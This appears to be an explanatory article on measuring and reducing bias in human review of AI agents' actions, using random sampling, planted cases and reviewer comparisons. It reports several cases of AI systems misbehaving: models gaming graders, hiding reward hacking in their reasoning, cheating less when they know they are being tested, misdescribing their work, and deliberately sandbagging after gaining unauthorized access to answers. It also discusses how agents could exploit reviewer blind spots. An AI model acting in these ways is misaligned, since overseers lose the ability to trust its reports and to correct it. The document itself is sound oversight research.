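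The higher court never needs to review a more liberal lower court's decision to admit evidence, because the facts must be ones the higher court would accept too. It has more reason to doubt a decision to exclude evidence. Reviewing every exclusion would make the lower court obey, so the reviews would find nothing, but reviewing none would let the lower court do as it liked. So when review is worthwhile, the higher court reviews exclusions at random, with probability 1/(1 + ε). The lower court disobeys just often enough that a reviewed exclusion has probability *k* of being wrong.

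This means that the share of reviewed exclusions that the higher court reverses depends only on how costly review is, and not on how much the two courts disagree. The number of reversals is no better as a guide to obedience. In one of Cameron and colleagues' examples, the cutoffs are 0 and 1, ε is one half, and the hidden facts shift a case's intrusiveness by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take 1,000 searches whose public facts suggest an intrusiveness of 0.2. About 367 of them fall in the disputed range. For three costs of review, the model gives:

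| Cost of review (*k*) | Disputed cases in which the lower court disobeys | Cases reviewed | Rulings reversed | Disobedient rulings that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71 | 188 | 47 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 212 | 282 | 141 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 367 | 0 | 0 | 367 |

The top row has few reversals because the lower court mostly obeys. In the bottom row, review is not worthwhile, so the lower court never obeys and is never reversed. Someone who judged obedience by counting reversals might think the court in the bottom row was the most obedient.

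The record of reversals also omits much of what review achieves. In the middle row, the higher court corrected 141 rulings, but the prospect of review had already changed about 155 others.

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search-and-seizure cases that losing parties appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was more conservative than most of the courts below it. If the lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was close to zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches. If the lower court had excluded the evidence and a liberal judge wrote the ruling, the chance was about 50%. If a more conservative judge wrote it, the chance was also about 50% for searches that were not very intrusive, but about 18% for intrusive ones.

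The large gap between admitted and excluded evidence strongly supports the model. The drop from 50% to 18% also fits, though it could more easily be due to chance. But these results only test predictions about which cases the Supreme Court reviews. Cameron and colleagues did not test the predictions about how lower courts rule, so their data are only indirect evidence that the risk of review makes lower courts obey.

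The Supreme Court also seems to consider an appeals court's record when choosing cases. Lindquist, Haire and Songer found in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals* that the Court's choices respond to how often an appeals court has been in conflict with it, including through past reversals. An appeals court with many reversals may therefore have attracted more scrutiny as well as made more mistakes.

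In the model, a higher court that reviews a case learns every fact, but a person who approves an AI agent's command may see only a short description that the agent wrote. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* notes that later models of how the Supreme Court audits lower courts also assumed a full and burdensome rehearing. An agent that could influence what the reviewer learns would have less reason to obey than the lower court in the model does.

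### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. These two behaviors look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader by changing what they believed about it. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. If each copy then did what its documents implied the grader would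 reward, the model was following the grader.

Several details of this design guard against other explanations:

- The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so a copy could not simply imitate them.
- Højmark and colleagues did not state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.
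- Each set of documents put the grader in conflict with someone else. In early trials without this conflict, models inferred that other people wanted whatever the documents said one party wanted.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. These came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

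| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. The gap between the copies is more informative than their individual rates, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. For example, both copies of the earlier checkpoint broke far fewer promises than that checkpoint had before it saw any documents.

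Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so training probably didn't just make the model more responsive to instructions from anyone.

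They also checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each version had been trained to please. Training the same model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. For those kinds of task, this is the best evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader cause it to adapt, because the two copies differed mainly in those beliefs.

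### What happened when a penalty reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read it for signs of misbehavior. *CoT Monitoring*, earlier work from OpenAI, found that reading the reasoning can catch cheating on coding tasks far better than looking at actions and outputs alone. It also found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passed this check could improve its behavior, at least when the training pressure was light.

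In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google has since described a training run in which pressure on the model's reasoning backfired. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by reward hacking less or by writing about it less.

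According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A reviewer who tracked how often the reasoning discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the problem. Counting the shortcuts that the model disclosed would have been misleading too. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, like the features that suggested them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

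| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not disclosed | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The reviewer would have seen a 10% improvement while the number of undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google removed the reasoning from view, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

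Training can make silent shortcuts more common because they score better, so the result does not show that the model set out to deceive anyone or had any idea who would read its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of prediction, because the model's behavior there changed with its beliefs. Google's run shows that a reviewer can get the same misleading record even if the model predicts nothing.

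Some models may also be better than others at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a benchmark of this ability, but the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model.

### Do models behave better when they know someone is measuring them?

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that at least one recent model changes its behaviour when it is told it is being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

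The post describes its results as very tentative, and the sentence may have worked partly by indicating that the model's conduct mattered. But if the effect is real, the model will look more honest in a test it recognizes than it is elsewhere.

The same post contains an example of misleading presentation. An automated grader had marked runs by Fable 5.2 as cheating. The author skimmed them and thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code. A reviewer who relied on the description would have approved the solutions.

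Højmark and colleagues cite an even clearer case from Anthropic's testing. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These examples make a falling cheating rate hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The drop could reflect real progress, models getting better at recognising tests, or both.

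### From graders to human reviewers

None of these experiments measured how an agent in ordinary use asks a person for approval. Højmark and colleagues studied beliefs about an automated grader, using checkpoints that OpenAI had not given safety training. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The Fable 5.2 test used an artificial environment. So there is no good estimate of how often deployed agents reword a request, shrink it or split it up because they expect a rejection.

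The effect could be weaker in deployment. Safety training may reduce it, and an agent whose training has ended does not normally learn from each new verdict. It can adapt to a particular reviewer only through what it remembers from the session or through a system such as Hedwig, which stores a developer's past decisions.

The effect could also be stronger with human reviewers. A grader often runs the code it scores, whereas a person may see only a command and a sentence of explanation, and tired reviewers check even less. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings, without changing its goals.

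### Learning the standard or learning the blind spots

Some adaptation to the reviewer is desirable. Training from feedback is supposed to produce an agent that has learned what a good reviewer would say and acts accordingly. An agent that proposes the smaller deletion without being told saves the reviewer's time. The later o3 checkpoint also broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

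An agent learns what the reviewer approves, including any mistakes the reviewer makes consistently. Suppose an agent can free disk space in two equally harmful ways. The reviewer refuses 90% of requests that list the files to be deleted, but only 10% of requests to run a script that hides them. If the agent makes 100 harmful requests, half of each kind, the reviewer refuses 50. If it learns to use the script every time, the reviewer refuses 10. The approval rate rises from 50% to 90%, which means that 90 harmful requests go ahead instead of 50.

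If the reviewer refused 90% of each kind of request, the agent would gain nothing by switching, and the best way to get approval would be to propose something harmless. So whether adaptation helps depends largely on whether the reviewer can detect a harmful request however the agent presents it, which is hard for someone who reads one-line prompts all day.

More training of the same kind may not fix the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores just as well as one that shares its developers' aims, so training on those scores does not favor the second. The two models behave differently only when the grader is absent or wrong, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's own descriptions will rarely notice those cases.

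## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

In random review, the overseer randomly selects which actions a person examines, using known probabilities, so the agent's predictions about the verdict can't bias the selection. A fairly small random sample can correct much of the bias that comes from relying on escalated cases, although it will usually miss very rare harms.

### A coin the agent cannot predict

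The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an arrangement called a human in the counterfactual loop, in which a system that needs a person's judgment predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. A biased coin flip determines whether the system also consults a real person, whose answer shows whether the prediction was right. The person can take a long time to answer because the system acts without waiting for the reply.

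*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes Christiano's reason for making the random selection of cases for human checking unpredictable. If the system can't tell which cases people will check, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the others, so good behavior in the checked cases is evidence of good behavior in the others.

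To measure an agent's conduct, the proposal has to be changed to apply the coin flip to every action, including those where the agent sees no need for a person's judgment. Otherwise an overconfident agent would keep its worst mistakes out of the sample.

Christiano's example is a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time, which gives about ten consultations in a million decisions. Ten are enough to expose an agent that is badly wrong about people. If half of its actions were unacceptable, the chance that all ten would look fine is about one in a thousand. But if 1% were unacceptable, the agent would take 10,000 bad actions in the million, and there would be about a 90% chance that the ten consultations missed them all.

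Christiano wanted occasional consultations mainly to give the system examples to learn from and to keep people in practice. An overseer needs many more consultations to estimate a failure rate.

### How many random reviews are enough?

Suppose a careful reviewer examines *n* randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of unacceptable actions is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Unless *n* is very small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

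| Random reviews, all acceptable | 95% upper bound on the rate of unacceptable actions | Time needed at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 33 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

If the overseer finds one unacceptable action in *n* reviews, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 47,000 reviews.

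When the sample is a small part of the total, the bound depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of actions, so a large deployment needs about as many reviews as a small one to reach the same bound. If Anthropic's staff read 50 random transcripts from the company's internal agents each week, in addition to the flagged ones, they would have read 2,600 after a year. If all of those were clean, the bound would be about 0.12% of transcripts. Among several billion transcripts, however, several million could still contain problems.

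### Combining escalated cases with a random sample

An overseer doesn't have to discard the cases that the agent escalated. Let *N* be the number of actions, *yᵢ* be 1 if the reviewer finds action *i* unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* be the chance that action *i* gets a review. The estimated rate of unacceptable actions is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*,

where the sum covers only the reviewed actions. This is the inverse-probability or Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It uses the same weights as the correction for selective labels, but here the overseer has set the chances of review and doesn't have to infer them.

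In the earlier example, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 200 were unacceptable, and it escalated 100. Suppose the overseer also has the reviewer examine a random tenth of the other 9,900. A typical result would be:

| | Reviewed | Chance of review | Unacceptable | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not escalated | 990 | 0.1 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
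| All | 1,090 | | 65 | | 200 |

Dividing 200 by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 2%. The raw rejection rate among the reviewed cases is 6%.

The random part could easily have contained 10 or 20 unacceptable actions instead of 15. Allowing for this, the overseer could conclude that between about 130 and 300 of the 10,000 actions were unacceptable. From the escalated cases alone, the overseer could conclude only that the number was between 50 and 9,950.

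The method is right on average, but a single estimate is much less reliable when the sample is smaller. If the reviewer examined only 99 of the 9,900, each unacceptable action found would count as 100. There would be a 22% chance of finding none, in which case the overseer would estimate the overall rate at 0.5%.

### Reviewing risky actions more often

The overseer can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling some kinds of action more heavily. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 unescalated actions deleted, sent or bought something, and 120 of these were unacceptable. The other 9,000 were routine, and 30 of these were unacceptable. With 600 reviews to spend, the overseer could divide them in several ways:

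| How the overseer spends 600 reviews | Unacceptable actions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample of all 9,900 | 9 | 48 |
| 300 risky and 300 routine | 41 | 33 |
| 500 risky and 100 routine | 67 | 52 |

The even split finds more bad actions than a plain random sample and gives a more accurate estimate. Shifting more of the sample to risky actions finds still more bad actions, but the estimate becomes less accurate than the random sample's, because each failure found among routine actions then counts as 90.

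Henderson and colleagues designed a tax audit method that uses the same sample to find unpaid tax and to estimate underpayment across all returns. It groups returns by predicted underpayment, chooses riskier groups more often, and then picks a return at random within the chosen group. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the estimate can be unbiased. In tests on past audit data, the method collected about as much money as the comparison methods, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. Adding a few random audits to a system that otherwise picked the most promising returns also greatly reduced the bias, but was not guaranteed to remove it.

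Reviewing the riskiest cases first is a good way to catch problems. In the triage simulation from *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, an overloaded auditor reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions when taking cases in order of arrival and 91.7% when taking the riskiest first. But cases at the bottom of such a queue may have no chance of review, so the results can't be used to make estimates about all cases.

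### How random tax audits work now

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs its random research audits through the National Research Program. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the program audited about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 for each tax year from 2007 to 2014. The program has since become much smaller. After tax year 2019, the IRS also replaced its traditional method with one that uses machine learning.

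For tax year 2021, the program selected 4,000 returns in two samples. The agency first sorted returns by features such as income and self-employment, and models predicted how likely each was to be wrong and by how much. For the first sample of 1,500, the agency formed subgroups based on how much the returns might reveal about new kinds of error, then drew at random within each. Every return had some chance of selection. The second sample of 2,500 targeted returns likely to lead to a large change in tax.

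Only the first sample was designed to represent all taxpayers, so the total of 4,000 overstates the evidence about the average return. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples would make the overall estimate more uncertain. The agency is looking at ways to add data from its ordinary audits, which would bring back the selection problem unless it can correct for how it chose which returns to audit.

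The IRS's rules for recording audit results would also suit AI oversight. Under its *National Research Program Overview* (2023), examiners must record every adjustment, however small and whether it favors the taxpayer or the government, because one sampled return can represent thousands. A return with no errors matters as much as one with large errors. An overseer of AI agents would need to record random reviews that found nothing wrong, which are easy to neglect because they call for no action.

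The program is also slow. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projections for tax year 2022 still relied on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, and that the update due in fall 2025 was late. Companies update AI agents far more often than governments rewrite tax law, so an estimate would need to be based on the version now in use.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

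Random selection doesn't make reviewers better at spotting problems. The IRS adjusts its results for errors that examiners miss, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in their skill and experience. GAO reports that this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost each year because individuals underreport what they owe from $145 billion to $278 billion. Almost half of the estimate comes from the adjustment, and the IRS has not analyzed why examiners miss so much.

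The correction may miss errors that nearly all the program's examiners overlook. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different issues from the regular examiners. Comparing a good regular examiner with a weaker one would not reveal the issues the specialists flagged.

An overseer can measure reviewers more directly with planted test cases, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Let *s* be the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of acceptable ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If the reviewer rejects a share *r* of a random sample, the estimated rate of unacceptable actions is

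(*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Suppose a reviewer rejects 1.5% of a random sample of actions and wrongly rejects 0.3% of acceptable actions. The true rate of unacceptable actions is about 2% if the reviewer catches 60% of them, but about 9% if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. If a reviewer who catches 13.6% examined 1,000 random actions and found nothing wrong, that would show only that the true rate was probably below 2.2%, compared with 0.3% for a perfect reviewer.

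False rejections matter more as bad actions become rarer. If only 0.01% of actions were unacceptable and the reviewer wrongly rejected 0.3% of the acceptable ones, at least 96% of rejections would be mistakes. Examining each rejection again, more closely, would take little work because there would be so few.

Ordinary work contains too few bad cases to measure *s* well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example where 95% of cases are routine, 3% are borderline and 2% are defects. A representative sample of 100 would contain two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 cases of each kind, missing one defect would change it by 2.5 points. The overseer would have to reweight the balanced sample's results before using them to estimate overall accuracy.

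The overseer can also use a planted case to test whether a rejection actually stops an action. Jarmak points out that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still allow the action to run. To check for this, the overseer can have someone reject a harmless planted action and see whether it runs anyway.

However, planted cases measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of problem the overseer thought to plant, so they can't show how often an agent does something unacceptable. If planted requests are cruder than real ones, or reviewers learn to recognize them, the measured catch rate will be too high.

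### Learning from differences between reviewers

An overseer who has only old records and no random sample can still test a new decision rule if reviewers differ in how lenient they are, using a method called contraction. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues developed it in 2017 for bail decisions, which produce selective labels.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 80 reoffend. To test a model, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and treat the 100 the model rates riskiest as if they had stayed in jail. If 40 of those 100 reoffended, 68 reoffenders remain among the other 800. Following the model would therefore have released as many people as the strict judge did, with 12 fewer reoffending.

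If harm becomes known only after someone approves an action, an overseer could use the same comparison to check whether a classifier would do better than human reviewers. The comparison requires data at the right level of leniency, which *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* calls a major drawback. It cannot test a classifier that is more lenient than the most lenient reviewer.

Contraction also assumes that lenient reviewers are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the records. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested this by training a model on candidates interviewed by the most lenient recruiters, then using it to predict hiring outcomes for candidates interviewed by strict recruiters. The predictions matched the actual outcomes well, so the lenient recruiters did not seem to be better at spotting good candidates. The assumption may still fail elsewhere, for example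 if the most lenient reviewers of an agent are also its most expert users.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) examines more formally what such differences can reveal. Reviewers must differ in how they decide, and cases must be assigned to them in a way that is unrelated to the cases' hidden features. The choice of reviewer must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision, and every kind of case must have some chance of an observed outcome.

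Even under these conditions, the overall rate can only be narrowed to a range. In the bail example, the overall reoffending rate is 10.8% if none of the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants would have reoffended, and 20.8% if all of them would have. The strict judge's records give a range of 8% to 28%. Because assignment was random, both ranges describe the same population, so the rate must lie where they overlap, between 10.8% and 20.8%.

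Chen and colleagues get a single figure by also assuming that hidden features affecting how much the choice of judge matters are unrelated to the outcome. The estimate is then the difference in reoffenders divided by the difference in releases, which here is 28 ÷ 100, or 28%. That is impossible because the rate can't exceed 20.8%. The assumption fails here because the defendants whom only the lenient judge releases are riskier than average. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong and derive the tightest possible bounds for when it doesn't hold.

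Random assignment can still be useful in practice. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) used the nearly random assignment of New York City bail judges to correct for missing outcomes. The resulting algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and no longer treated white and Black defendants differently when they had the same potential for misconduct.

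### Cases that no reviewer sees

Comparing lenient and strict reviewers provides no information about actions the agent never escalates, because neither kind of reviewer sees them. To learn about those actions, the overseer has to vary what the agent escalates.

An overseer could randomly assign sessions to a normal or a more cautious escalation rule. Suppose that per 10,000 actions, the normal rule escalates 100, of which 50 are unacceptable, and the cautious rule escalates 500, of which 90 are unacceptable. Of the extra 400 cases, 40 are unacceptable, or 10%. This rate shows how risky the actions just beyond the normal cutoff are, but the 9,500 actions that the cautious rule doesn't escalate still have no verdict.

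*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* describes a similar limit in trials of AI advice. Researchers can estimate the difference between two systems that people use, but they can only put bounds on the performance of a system that nobody has used yet.

The overseer can narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the unseen cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind for predictive algorithms. In the example with 10,000 actions, the maximum number of unacceptable actions falls from 9,950 to 5,000 assuming unescalated actions are no more likely to be unacceptable than escalated ones, and to 545 assuming they are at most a tenth as likely. The verdicts are the same in every case, so the overseer needs a good reason for the assumption behind the published range.

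### What if the agent can predict the individual reviewer?

An agent that knows who is on duty can bias a comparison between reviewers. It might save doubtful requests for the lenient reviewer and send only safe ones to the strict reviewer. The lenient reviewer's approved actions would then cause more harm partly because that reviewer received riskier requests. A random duty roster wouldn't prevent this if the agent could see the roster before making its requests.

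The agent could also adapt the action to the reviewer, for example by proposing a smaller deletion to the strict reviewer. The two reviewers would then judge different actions. To avoid both problems, the overseer should assign a reviewer only after the agent has made its final request, and the agent should not learn who the reviewer is. The agent could still infer the reviewer's identity from clues such as the time of day.

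Correcting old records becomes harder if behavior changes in response to the rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly retrain on data from a population that reacts to them. In one example, learning only from accepted cases leads to a model arbitrarily far from the one the system should settle on. An overseer who kept adjusting the escalation rule using only approved cases would face the same difficulty if the agent learned what gets approved.

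The methods therefore measure different things and depend on different conditions:

| Method | What it measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | How often the agent's actions are unacceptable | The agent can't tell which actions people will check |
| Heavier sampling of risky actions | The same rate, often more precisely | The overseer knows each action's chance of review, and none is zero |
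| Planted cases | How often reviewers catch a known kind of problem | The planted cases resemble real ones |
| Contraction | Whether a new rule would decide better than existing reviewers | Reviewers receive similar cases and use hidden information equally well |
| Random assignment of escalation rules | How risky the cases near the cutoff are | The agent does not change its actions to suit the rule |
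| Worst-case bounds | The range of rates that fits the verdicts | The verdicts are correct |

### Objections to random review

Reviewers who check actions at random spend most of their time on ones that turn out to be fine. Even taxpayers whose returns are correct may have to pay an accountant and spend considerable time gathering documents for a random audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) recommends paying them if the audit doesn't change their tax bill and there was no fraud. With AI agents, most of the burden falls on the reviewers, but users may object to a stranger reading private work that nobody had flagged.

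The time spent on review is easier to justify when one sample serves many decisions. A thousand reviews at two minutes each take about one working week, which is little for a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised for millions of customers. It could be too much for a small team with one agent, which may have to rely on the developer's tests instead.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. If one action in a million is catastrophic, an agent that takes ten million actions a month will cause about ten catastrophes in that time. A random sample of 30,000 actions would have only a 3% chance of including one. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million reviews that found no catastrophe. For such harms, an overseer would do better to limit what the agent can do and to test it on simulated emergencies.

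Random review after the agent has acted also comes too late for irreversible actions. Holding a random 1% of actions for review would prevent at most about 1% of the harm. An overseer can instead require approval for every irreversible type of action, such as deleting a backup. These actions then enter the estimate with a review probability of 1, and random review can cover the rest.

The method fails if the agent can tell which actions people will check. If an agent recognized random checks and reacted as Claude Fable 5.2 did when told that it was in a benchmark, overseers would estimate its cheating rate at 7% instead of 34%, no matter how many runs they reviewed.

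The random draw that selects cases for review should happen after the agent has committed to an action, on a system that the agent can't read. In a long task, an agent that notices a check on one step may behave better on the next, so it is safer to draw whole sessions and review them after they end. The overseer can also test for leaks by comparing checked and unchecked sessions on something that software records for all of them, such as the number of files deleted. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the agent may have known about the checks.

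An agent that can interfere with the review is harder to guard against. In a discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner objects that grading takes place on a physical system, which an AI might find a way to manipulate. Wei Dai replies that the risk seems much smaller if a simple program compares the AI's stored answer with one that people produced independently. But Dai concedes that a system that optimizes only for a good grade would behave well whenever tampering was impossible. Random review can't expose such a system unless it has a chance to tamper in some of the sampled cases and the tampering is recorded.

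### What to publish beside an approval rate

An approval rate becomes much more informative when the overseer also publishes how cases reached the reviewer and what happened to the rest. For the agent with 10,000 actions, the figures might look like this:

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent version and period | One version, one month |
| What the agent could do without asking | Any action it was confident about |
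| Total actions | 10,000 |
| Escalation rate | 1% |
| Approval rate for escalated actions | 50% |
| Random reviews of other actions | 990, of which 975 were acceptable (98.5%) |
| Estimated share of all actions that were unacceptable | 2% (range 1.3–3%) |
| Estimated unacceptable actions that went ahead without prior review | 150 (range 85–245) |
| Planted unacceptable actions that reviewers caught | 50 of 50 |

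The catch rate on planted cases also needs a margin of error. By the rule of three, a reviewer who caught all 50 planted cases could still be missing up to about 6% of such cases.

The overseer should keep the two approval rates separate. Combining all 1,090 reviews would give an approval rate of 94%, but doubling the number of random reviews would raise it to about 96% even if the agent and the reviewer stayed the same.
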